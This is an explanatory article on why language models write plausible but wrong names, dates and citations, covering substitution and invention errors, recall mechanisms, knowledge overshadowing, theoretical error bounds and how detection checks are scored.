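# Plausible but wrong names and dates in text written by language models, and how to catch them

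## What a substituted name or date is, and how checks are scored

People use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write summaries, articles, translations and reports. The text is usually grammatical and coherent, but it sometimes contains a wrong name, date or place. Often the model has substituted something of the same kind, such as another year or the name of a scientist's colleague. Researchers call such errors "hallucinations", a loose term for fluent statements by a model that are false or unsupported.

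In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Anthropic's model Claude, in April 2026, to summarise a study he had published with Kirsten Jack in 2018. The summary gave the year as 2019 and included a result that appears nowhere in the study, that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study, *Rhyme and reason* (Illingworth and Jack, 2018), interpreted poems from poetry workshops on environmental change and did not measure memory. The summary was well written, and Illingworth remarks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked. He caught the errors only because the paper was his.

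### Substitution, invention and the wrong role

Here, an entity is a particular person, place, organisation, date, work or quantity that a text names. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) start with things that have proper names and note that the term is commonly extended to dates, times and prices. The entity span is the exact stretch of text that names the entity, such as "April 1953". Finding the spans takes some judgement about what counts as an entity and where its name begins and ends, and a word like "Washington" can name a man, a city, a government or a sports team.

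A substitution is a wrong entity in place of the right one of the same kind, in otherwise coherent text, such as the 2019 in Illingworth's summary. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, call this an entity error and test for it by asking whether changing that single entity can make the whole sentence true. In their example, the footballer Lionel Messi's birthday is given as 12 June 1987 instead of 24 June. The wrong entity can be very close to the right one. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), a model gave the correct day and month of Mikhail Pashnin's birth but the wrong year, 1986 instead of 1989. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) gives examples of model errors in which the American town of Ronkonkoma has the ZIP code 11777 instead of 11779, and Jennifer Coolidge replaces Maria Bello in the cast of the film *Grown Ups*. Human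 writers make the same kind of error. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, counted 57 wrong named entities and 24 wrong dates among 234 corrections in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

An invention is an entity that does not exist. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, complained about a site called News-USA Today. EFF wrote that within two months the site had quoted five supposed EFF staff experts, none of whom exist. After EFF contacted the site, it published a story quoting an EFF executive director who does not exist either. EFF left open whether a model or a person made these people up, but they are inventions either way. The 27% in Illingworth's summary is also an invention, because the study has no memory finding that it could have replaced.

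Substitutions seem to be more common than inventions. When Mishra and colleagues had students annotate answers from three 2023 models, entity errors made up 48.3% of the errors and inventions 14.1%. *FactNet* (2026) attributes 34% of two models' wrong answers to confused entities, 28% to substituted dates, 24% to distorted values, and the remaining 14% mostly to fabrication. The categories do not match exactly, and the models are no longer current. Illingworth's impression is that he now almost never gets invented references but still gets subtler misstatements of real sources. That is one user's experience, but if it holds generally, a growing share of the remaining errors are about things that exist.

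Mishra and colleagues consider a wrong entity easy to correct, because one good reference settles it, and an invented one harder, because no single source can show that something doesn't exist. EFF's earlier experience supports this. In 2025 the Arabian Post quoted a supposed EFF privacy advocate named Linh Nguyen, and EFF had to ask its own staff and then search the whole digital privacy field to be reasonably sure that she was fictitious. But a substitution is harder to suspect in the first place, because a real person with a long record doesn't make a checker suspicious the way an unknown expert with no trace online does.

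A real entity can therefore be the wrong one, and checking whether it exists will not reveal the error. The same EFF post describes how WinBuzzer, a technology news site, quoted Corynne McSherry and Eva Galperin from articles that neither had written. WinBuzzer's editor admitted that the quotations were bogus and blamed his AI tools. Both women work at EFF and might well have commented, but the words attributed to them were not theirs. A date can be wrong in the same way. The day someone died is a real date from that person's life, but it is a wrong answer when the question is when they were born.

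### Watson and Wilkins

Two sentences about the structure of DNA contain one substituted name and one substituted year:

> In April 1953 Nature published the double-helix model of DNA by James Watson and Maurice Wilkins. They received a Nobel Prize for it in 1963.

The name should be Francis Crick and the year 1962. *A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid* (Watson and Crick, 1953), published on 25 April, proposed the model. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 1962* lists Crick, Watson and Wilkins as winners, each with a third of the prize.

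The year is off by one, and most readers don't know the right one. The wrong name is much harder to notice, because Wilkins was a real scientist who worked on DNA at King's College London. Nature printed three papers on the subject that day, as King's College London's *Publishing the findings* recounts, and Wilkins wrote one of them with two colleagues. Watson and Crick thank him by name at the end of theirs, so anyone who searches their paper for "Wilkins" will find him. He also shared the prize with Watson, so with the year corrected, the second sentence is true of Watson and Wilkins, which lends the first sentence support it doesn't deserve. Many readers would notice the error in an example from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), where a model names Thomas Edison as the inventor of the telephone. The Wilkins error is less obvious because the names are familiar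 and often appear together, and only his authorship of the DNA model is false.

Whether an entity is an error also depends on what it should agree with. A source error departs from the document that someone asked the model to summarise, transcribe or translate. A world error departs from the facts, with or without a document. Belikova and Rykov (2026) draw this distinction between faithfulness and factuality in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, and note that text can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, if a student's essay dates the prize to 1963 instead of 1962, a summary that repeats 1963 is faithful to the essay but contains a world error. Changing the date to 1962 would fix that error but introduce a source error. Source errors matter more to someone transcribing an interview, and world errors matter more to someone writing an encyclopedia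 entry. Illingworth's 2019 was both a source error and a world error.

### One token at a time

A model writes such sentences one token at a time. A token can be a whole word or part of one, so a single surname can take several steps. Jurafsky and Martin define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model computes a probability for each possible continuation, and together these form a probability distribution. In their example, the model continues "So long and thanks for" by giving "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the program draws one candidate at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. After "all" is added, the most likely next word is "the", with a probability of 0.77.

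Models answer questions in the same way. After "Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'?", a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles" and, after "Charles", to "Darwin". It was trained on a great deal of text about Darwin in which these words follow each other.

Suppose a model is continuing a sentence that so far ends "by James Watson and", and it gives "Francis" a probability of 0.90 and "Maurice" 0.05 (these numbers are invented). A program that picks words at random according to these probabilities will write "Maurice" about one time in twenty. The model then predicts the next word from text that includes "Maurice", so "Wilkins" becomes by far the most likely, and the sentence reads as smoothly as the correct one would have. No step in this process checks the finished name against a record of who wrote the paper. Even a program that always picks the most likely word will write the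 wrong name if the model gives that name the highest probability.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A check on names and dates, whether a person or a program carries it out, goes through the entities and either flags each one as suspect or lets it pass. If the truth about every entity is known, the results fall into four groups. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, supply realistic numbers. They took biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 15% of the entities were wrong, and tried five automatic scores on them. At its best setting, the best of the five found 66% of the errors, and 38% of its flags were justified. Scaled to 1,000 entities, that comes to roughly these counts:

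| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entities | 99 | 51 | 150 |
| Right entities | 161 | 689 | 850 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of errors that the check finds, here 99 out of 150, or 66%. The false positive rate is the share of correct entities that it wrongly flags, 161 out of 850, or 19%. Precision is the share of flagged entities that are wrong, 99 out of 260, or 38%. Someone who followed up every flag would look into 161 correct entities to find 99 errors, and would miss the other 51. Papers often combine precision and recall into F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 0.48.

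Precision can mislead because it depends on how many errors the text contains. Error rates differ a lot between models. In *Beyond Questions*, the share of statements that contradicted the reference ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5 Mini to 18.2% for Llama 4 Scout. If the check from the table is applied to a text in which only 20 of 1,000 entities are wrong, with the same recall and false positive rate, it finds 13 of the errors and flags about 186 correct entities. Its precision drops from 38% to under 7%, so a check that is useful on a text with many errors can raise too many false alarms to be useful on a more accurate one.

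Many programs give each entity a score instead of a yes or no, and the user picks the threshold above which an entity is flagged. Suppose a program scores six spans of the DNA example for suspicion. "1963" gets 0.6, "April 1953" 0.4 and "Maurice Wilkins" 0.3, while "Nature", "James Watson" and "Nobel Prize" stay below 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, the program catches the wrong year, misses the wrong name, "Maurice Wilkins", and raises no false alarm. At 0.25, it catches both errors but also flags the correct "April 1953". Recall therefore rises from one half to 100%, precision falls from 100% to two thirds, and the false positive rate rises from zero to one in four.

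AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a check ranks entities without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the check scores a random wrong entity as more suspect than a random right one. The DNA example has two wrong entities and four right ones, which makes eight pairs. The wrong entity has the higher score in every pair except Wilkins against "April 1953", so the AUC is 7/8, or about 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The check in the table had an AUC of 0.78, even though most of its flags were false alarms. The simplest of the five scores, which uses only the probability of each token, had an AUC of 0.57.

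Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which entities are wrong. Testers either have people label real output or deliberately put substitutions into a correct text. With planted errors, the testers know exactly which entities are wrong, but Yeh and colleagues warn that altered text can be unrealistic. Human labels can be uncertain. The annotators whom Mishra and colleagues trained agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a sentence contained an error, and 60.3% of the time on its exact type.

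Scores also depend on the unit counted. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which one prediction's score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the answer key marks characters, words, entities or sentences. They conclude that headline scores from different tests are not directly comparable. The table above also reflects such choices, since Yeh and colleagues count phrases such as "strategic thinking" as entities and label neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct. A check that looked only at names, dates and places would have fewer easy words to pass over and, in those same biographies, would face an error rate that often exceeded 30%.

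## How a model comes to write the wrong name or date, and which are most at risk

### The right kind of entity, but the wrong one

The second sentence of the DNA example begins "They received a Nobel Prize for it in", and a year is due next. Suppose a model gives 35% of the probability to 1962, the correct year, 62% to other years, mostly close ones such as 1961 and 1963, and 3% to words that aren't years, such as "Stockholm" (these numbers are invented). A program that draws the next word at random according to these probabilities will write a year 97% of the time and a wrong year 62% of the time. A program that always takes the most likely word would instead write 1962, as long as every wrong year gets less than 35%.

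The model predicts the kind of entity with near certainty and the specific one with much less, because it has far more text from which to learn the kind. Any sentence with a year after "in" helps it learn that a year fits here, but only sentences about this particular prize can teach it that the year is 1962. Many sentences give the year of a Nobel Prize, but there may be only one, or none, that gives the year of an ordinary scientist's doctorate.

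Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's own dissertation. Each answered in the expected form, with a title, a university and a year. ChatGPT dated the dissertation to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon, DeepSeek to 2005 at Harvard and Llama to 2007 at MIT. The three titles were all different and plausible for a computer scientist, but none was right, and the dissertation is from 2001.

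Codes show the same gap more clearly. The Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of signs and symptoms of disease, gives each term a code made up of "HP:" and seven digits. A model can learn this format from a few examples, but it has to learn the digits one term at a time because it can't work them out from the term. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on these codes. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got only about 8% right.

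### How a model recalls a fact

A language model is a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each token of the text, and each layer updates these vectors. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's vector to another's.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traces how Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, recalls facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name into the vector of its last token, so the vector at "James" represents LeBron James. Later heads read the requested attribute, such as a birthplace, from that vector and move it to the end of the text, where the model computes the next word. Earlier research found much the same sequence in other models.

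The evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers ran the model once on a name it had learned about and once on a name it hadn't. They copied the internal values from the first run into the second, one location at a time, and measured how far each copy restored the right prediction. The locations that restored it carry the fact.

This suggests how a model can substitute a wrong detail for the right one. The wording of the sentence indicates that a year or a place should come next, whatever the subject is, but the particular year or place has to come from the vector of the subject's name. If that vector holds little about the attribute, the model can still produce a year or a place, though not necessarily the right one.

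### Familiar names and missing facts

Developers train chat models to decline when they lack an answer, so something inside the model must distinguish having an answer from lacking one. Ferrando and colleagues looked for it with sparse autoencoders, which split a vector into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

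Researchers found some features in the middle layers that are active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activate a known-entity feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activate an unknown-entity feature. The same features distinguish known from unknown players, films, cities and songs. On 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features were active more often, as expected.

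These features also affect what the model does. The researchers asked the smaller Gemma chat model 100 questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the model declined almost every time, and when they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often. The model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature also made the later heads pay less attention to the name, which interferes with recall. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

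But these features respond to the name, and a familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model has the fact. Under the definition above, a film counts as known once the model gets two of its attributes right, so the model may still lack the third.

In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that promote a refusal are active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declined to say which sport Michael Batkin plays, because the name is unfamiliar. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined to name a paper by the less well-known Josh Batson. When researchers suppressed the familiar-name features, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too. His name had suppressed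 the refusal even though the model had no paper of his to name. The researchers had to suppress the features strongly compared with their normal activity, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

Maurice Wilkins's name would presumably pass the same test of familiarity, but so do some names that don't refer to anything real. *Beyond Questions* asked three models for facts about 100 made-up entities, such as the "Valdora Strait" and the "Helios Prize for Digital Arts", and told them to return an empty list for any subject they didn't know. GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

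### When a common fact crowds out a rarer one

A model can also write the wrong name even when the right one was in its training text, because a more common fact resembles it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), many of the same researchers tried to predict how often it happens. Their opening example is a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un, because "North Korea" had overshadowed "singer".

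The definition starts from two groups of true statements that share some words and differ in others. In one test, each training example asks where an event took place and then describes the event. The answer is Dubai for five of the events and Istanbul for one. The question is the shared part of the prompt, and the description is the distinct part. If the model answers "Dubai" when the prompt describes the Istanbul event, it has combined part of one true statement with part of another to make a false one.

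To measure this, the researchers compare two probabilities. The recall rate, RR, is how often the model gives the common answer when that answer is right. The hallucination rate, HR, is how often it gives the same answer to the rarer prompt, where it is wrong. The relative hallucination rate is

> R = HR / RR

If a model answers "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and for 45% of the Istanbul events, R is 0.5. Dividing by RR corrects for how well the model learned the common answer. If R is 1, the distinct part of the prompt doesn't change how often the model gives the common answer.

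Zhang and colleagues relate R to three quantities. P is relative popularity, the number of training statements with the common answer divided by the number with the rarer one, so it is 5 in the Dubai example. L is relative length, the number of tokens in the shared and distinct parts together divided by the number in the distinct part. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", they count "singer" as one token and the rest as six, which makes L equal to 7. S is the size of the model, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The law has the same form for all three:

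> R(P) = α log(P/P<sub>c</sub>)
>
> R(L) = β log(L/L<sub>c</sub>)
>
> R(S) = γ log(S/S<sub>c</sub>)

The Greek letters and the values with a subscript c are constants that the researchers fit to their measurements. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the ratio raises R by the same amount. Going from 5 to 10 Dubai events per Istanbul event raises R as much as going from 50 to 100.

Nobody can count exactly how often a fact occurs in ordinary training text, because people can phrase it in so many ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models from scratch on artificial sentences of random tokens, so that they controlled every count. They varied P from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100, one at a time, and used models from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. R rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of whichever quantity they varied. They then further trained existing models on ordinary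 sentences about made-up facts, including the times and places of events. The lines from the artificial data predicted the new rates with an average relative error of 8.0%.

In the 2024 experiments, Llama-2-7B's relative hallucination rate on the times of events rose from 45.7% when the common answers outnumbered the rare ones by 10 to 1 to 70.5% at 100 to 1. For places, it rose from 51.2% to 74.4%. But the law can only hold over a limited range, because it would soon predict rates above 100%. Llama-2-7B already reached 100% on random tokens at a ratio of 100 to 1.

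A model that gives a common wrong answer has often learned the rarer right one too, but the common one outweighs it. Zhang and colleagues developed a way of generating text that first masks the prompt's words in turn to find the neglected word, such as "singer". It computes the next token's probabilities with and without that word, then subtracts the log probabilities without it from those with it. This makes the model less likely to choose answers that the prompt would have produced without "singer". On their artificial test, the method raised Mistral-7B's share of exactly right answers from 21.6% to 49.5%.

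There is less evidence from finished commercial models, because outsiders can't inspect their training text, and it consists mainly of examples. GPT-4o gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive when the question was short, but 50% when a longer description of the experiment surrounded the word "dead". DeepSeek-V3 made the kind of error that reference checkers have to find when it attributed Yi Tay's paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* to Kaplan, who wrote a much better-known paper on scaling laws.

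### Do larger models overshadow more?

The third law implies that larger models are more prone to these errors. That would be a concern, since the models people use now are far larger than any in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to compression. They argue that a larger model generalises better from common patterns, and so applies them to the exceptions too.

Their own figures give only moderate support. In the 2024 test on random tokens, the average rate for the Pythia models, which were built for such comparisons, rose from 77.3% at 160 million parameters to 82.1% at 2.8 billion. That is a small rise for a model more than seventeen times the size, and the models in between had almost the same rate as the smallest. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B had rates of around 90%, but they differ from Pythia in more than size. In the test on times of events, the 2.8-billion-parameter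 Phi-2 did slightly worse than the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J at a ratio of 100 to 1.

*Beyond Questions* allows a rough comparison with newer models. It tested 20 of them in September and October 2026, asked each one to state everything it could about 500 subjects, and compared samples of the statements with Wikipedia and other web pages. The table lists three families from the smallest model to the largest. The middle column leaves out statements that the reference pages neither supported nor contradicted.

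| Model | Contradicted, of all statements | Contradicted, of statements the reference settled | Reference facts the model stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.8% | 37% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.4% | 31% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.2% | 31% | 16.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | 10% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.0% | 10% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8% | 9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.5% | 3% | 8.9% |
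| GPT-5 Mini | 2.0% | 3% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.7% | 7% | 26.4% |

Within both the Gemma and Claude families, the largest model is no more error-prone than the smallest. GPT-5.4 has a higher error rate than the smaller models in its family, but it also states about three times as many of the reference facts as GPT-5 Nano, so it attempts harder ones. Size doesn't determine the error rate across families either. Llama 4 Scout, which had the largest share of its statements contradicted, has 109 billion parameters, far more than any of the Gemma models.

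The law could still hold, because it describes what happens when popularity and length stay fixed. A larger model might be more prone to overshadowing in any given pair of facts and still make fewer errors overall, because it has learned many more facts. But the overall rate is what matters to someone checking a text, and the 2026 figures give no reason to trust a small model's names and dates more than a large one's.

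### Facts that appear only once

A model can get a fact wrong because it appears too rarely in the training text, even when no similar fact competes with it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum rate for errors like this. They start from the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. For example, a list might contain half true birthdays and half random false ones. A model can sort this list by labeling an entry true whenever it assigns that entry more than a certain probability. If nothing in the training text distinguishes the true birthdays, the sorting is no better than guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its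 error rate on this sorting task, with some corrections. Guessing gets half the list wrong, so nearly all the birthdays of this kind that the model writes will be wrong.

The share of birthdays missing from the training text can be estimated with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In a sample drawn from a large collection, the share of items that appear exactly once estimates the chance that the next item drawn will be new. If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once, then about a fifth of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthday doesn't appear there at all. A model fresh from its first stage of training should therefore get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

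The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

> error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. With s at 20% and 100 million examples, the second and third terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, leaving a minimum of 18%, less δ. With only a million examples, the third term grows to nearly 12 points and the minimum falls below 8%.

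The argument assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so that nothing else the model has learned helps to predict them. This fits birthdays well but the year of a discovery less well, since the scientist's career narrows the range. That may be one reason why wrong years are so often close to the right one. The bound also assumes that questions come from the same distribution as the training text and that this text contains no errors. Real training text does contain errors, which should lead to more mistakes.

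Calibration is the assumption that matters most in practice. The first stage of training, learning to predict text, pushes a model towards being calibrated, but later stages can push it away. A model can avoid errors entirely by answering only what it has stored and otherwise replying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues therefore stress that the errors are inevitable only in models that have had just the first stage of training.

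An earlier version of the theory, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not allow for "I don't know" as an answer and required unseen statements to be about equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that bound becomes uninformative once the training text grows too large relative to the number of plausible statements it leaves out, and that removing this limit requires another assumption about probabilities. So the theory is better at explaining why models get rare, patternless facts wrong than at predicting a particular chatbot's error rate.

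### Why the guessing continues

Models could learn to decline when they are unsure of a date, but wrong dates survive the later stages of training. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model has a 35% chance of getting a year right, guessing earns 0.35 points on average and declining earns zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, scores better on average than declining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

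They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question and deducting more points for errors when the threshold is higher. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the guess at the year has an expected score of 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30, and declining is better. At 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points.

This remains an argument about incentives, and the paper doesn't include an experiment in which changing the grading made a model more cautious. But models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer, so the behaviour can clearly change. On Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of 1,000 short factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% when the prompt contained only the question. In August 2026 Epoch AI started adding an instruction not to abstain. Among the models it tested again, the average share of questions declined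 fell from 15% to under 1%. The instruction makes it easier to compare what the models have stored, but the drop also shows that a single line in a prompt can turn refusals into guesses. A user who insists on a complete answer may well have the same effect.

### Error rates in 2026

Closed-book tests, in which a model has no access to the web or to documents, measure how reliable its stored knowledge is. This reliability has improved quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on one such test, SimpleQA Verified, rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro.

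The evaluation company Artificial Analysis runs a harder test, *AA-Omniscience*, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores zero. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the more recent leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% of these difficult questions wrongly when it couldn't look anything up.

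People seldom ask a model for a string of difficult facts, and models make fewer errors when they choose what to mention. *Beyond Questions* found that 7.0% of the statements written by 20 models contradicted the reference. Another 43.8% could be neither confirmed nor contradicted, and some of those must be wrong too. Among the remaining statements, about one in eight was wrong. These figures are approximate, because another model judged the statements, and it agreed with human judges 83% of the time in a small check. The study also didn't include the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4.

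An individual text can be free of errors. Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and found that several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made nothing up. But this was only one biography, and progress is uneven. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), five recent models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they named, and the best of them did no better than the best model of 2024. Inventing a package is different from getting a real name wrong, but both come from the same weakness with exact names.

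### What to check first

No study has ranked entities by risk across many models and kinds of text, so the order below is a judgement based on the mechanisms and error rates above.

1. **Details about little-known people, places and works.** These are the facts a model is most likely to have met once or never. The evidence on obscurity is mixed, because some models decline when a subject is obscure. In *Beyond Questions*, the reference supported 37% of DeepSeek V3.2's statements about the least documented subjects and 48% about the best documented, but for GPT-5.4 the figures ran the other way, 69% and 62%. GPT-5.4 also returned nothing at all for 32 of 100 people. A checker often doesn't know which sort of model wrote a text, and an obscure subject is also where a reader is least likely to notice an error.

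2. **Names with a more famous neighbour.** This covers colleagues, co-authors, relatives, namesakes and works with similar titles. Familiarity can switch off a refusal, and the more common fact can then take the place of the right one. In a trial run for *Beyond Questions*, GPT-5.4 credited the Donald L. Conner House to the architect Bruce Goff and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma. Both were wrong, but Goff did teach in Norman, so the two errors fit together. Shared names are risky too: Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, found that models chose the right meaning of an ambiguous name 85% of the time on average, and as little as 75% when the prompt gave few clues.

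3. **Exact dates.** A birthday has 364 wrong alternatives that look just as good. Dates of birth and death were among the details that the reference contradicted most often in *Beyond Questions*, along with locations, nationalities, birthplaces and the directors and casts of films. One model had the cinematographer Robbie Ryan born in 1977 instead of 1970. That list partly reflects how often models mention such details, so it doesn't prove that a date is riskier than, say, a job title.

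4. **Citation details.** A reference contains an author, a title, a year and often a volume, page or identifier, and any one of them can be wrong while the rest are right. They come fourth only because many references are to well-known works. A reference to an obscure paper by someone with a famous colleague belongs at the top, since it combines all four risks.

Well-known facts about well-known subjects come last. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

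Nothing in the DNA example is obscure, so the names to check first are those closely associated with other famous names. Watson, Crick and Wilkins shared a Nobel Prize, so "Maurice Wilkins" is the one to start with. Looking up that name and then the only two dates, "April 1953" and "1963", would find both errors.

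## Why reading for fluency misses a wrong name

Someone reading for fluency notices bad grammar, a sentence that doesn't follow from the last one, a change of tone, or a word of the wrong kind. If the DNA example credited the double helix to "James Watson and Tuesday", every reader would notice. "Maurice Wilkins" has none of these faults. Like "Francis Crick", it names a man who worked on DNA in the 1950s, and it fits the sentence without any other changes. In the second sentence, 1963 fits as well as 1962. Programs that score fluency have the same weakness.

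### How little a wrong name changes perplexity

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The model gives each token a probability, p, based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

> perplexity = exp(−(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N)

Fluent text has low perplexity, which means its tokens are easy to predict. A perplexity of 8 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among eight equally likely ones.

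Suppose a wrong one-token name with a probability of 0.20 replaces the right name, which has a probability of 0.35, in a 200-token passage. If the other probabilities stay the same, the average log probability falls by ln(0.35/0.20)/200, or about 0.003, so perplexity rises by about 0.3%, for example from 8.00 to 8.02. A correct but unusual word can raise it more. If a synonym with a probability of 0.03 replaces a common word with a probability of 0.30, perplexity rises by about 1.2%, about four times as much as with the wrong name.

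A less likely name raises perplexity more. With the invented probabilities used earlier, 0.90 for "Francis" and 0.05 for "Maurice", writing "Maurice" instead of "Francis" raises perplexity by about 1.5%, roughly as much as the unusual synonym does. The surname adds almost nothing, because "Wilkins" is nearly certain after "Maurice".

A wrong name can also lower perplexity. If the model gives the wrong name a probability of 0.35 and the right one 0.20, the text with the error scores as slightly more fluent than the correct text. This happens when a common fact overshadows a rarer one. Scoring each name separately avoids the averaging but doesn't solve this problem, and in Yeh and colleagues' biographies a score of that kind did little better than guessing.

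These measures also respond more strongly to grammar than to sense. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, compared acceptable and unacceptable versions of sentences in four older models, including GPT-3. Some of the unacceptable versions were ungrammatical because they used "ever" without the negative word it needs. Others were grammatical but made no sense, such as "Some head injury is too trivial to be ignored". In all four models, the ungrammatical versions made a key word much less probable, and the senseless ones had a smaller effect. A sentence with a substituted name is usually both grammatical and sensible, so the substitution probably changes such a score even less.

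### Why similarity scores miss it too

Some checks score how similar a text is to a trusted version, and the simplest count shared words. The correct first sentence of the DNA example, which ends with "James Watson and Francis Crick", has 16 words, and the incorrect version with Wilkins contains 14 of them, or 88%. A correct paraphrase, "Francis Crick and James Watson described the structure of DNA in Nature in spring 1953", contains only 11, or 69%. Any threshold low enough for the paraphrase to pass also lets the error through. If a 200-word summary differs from the trusted version only by one wrong year, 199 words still match.

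Other scores compare meanings. A model turns each text into a vector, and the score depends on the angle between the two vectors. These scores handle paraphrase better. But models learn such vectors from the contexts in which words occur, and "Crick" and "Wilkins" occur in much the same contexts, so swapping them should move the vector only slightly, and even less in a long text. A high score is therefore weak evidence that two texts name the same people, though it is good evidence that they are about the same subject.

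### The Moses illusion

People miss substituted names even when they know the right ones. Asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most answer "two", although in the Bible Noah took them. Erickson and Mattson described this Moses illusion in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). They warned participants that some questions might be faulty before asking four like this. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reports that people who knew the right name still answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time. When Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements to mark true or false, which is closer to fact-checking, people still accepted 26.5% of the false ones.

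The illusion depends on how closely the wrong name resembles the right one. Erickson and Mattson also tried other names in place of Noah's, and "Nixon" fooled nobody. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulates two decades of such experiments. In a Dutch one from 1990, people accepted 29% of statements with a closely related wrong name and 16% of those with a less related one. A shared surname can also make a wrong name harder to notice. In an experiment from 2000, people answered correctly 91% of the time when the wrong name was unrelated to the right one, 77% when the two sounded alike (as with Louis Armstrong in place of Neil Armstrong on the moon), and 67% when they were related in meaning.

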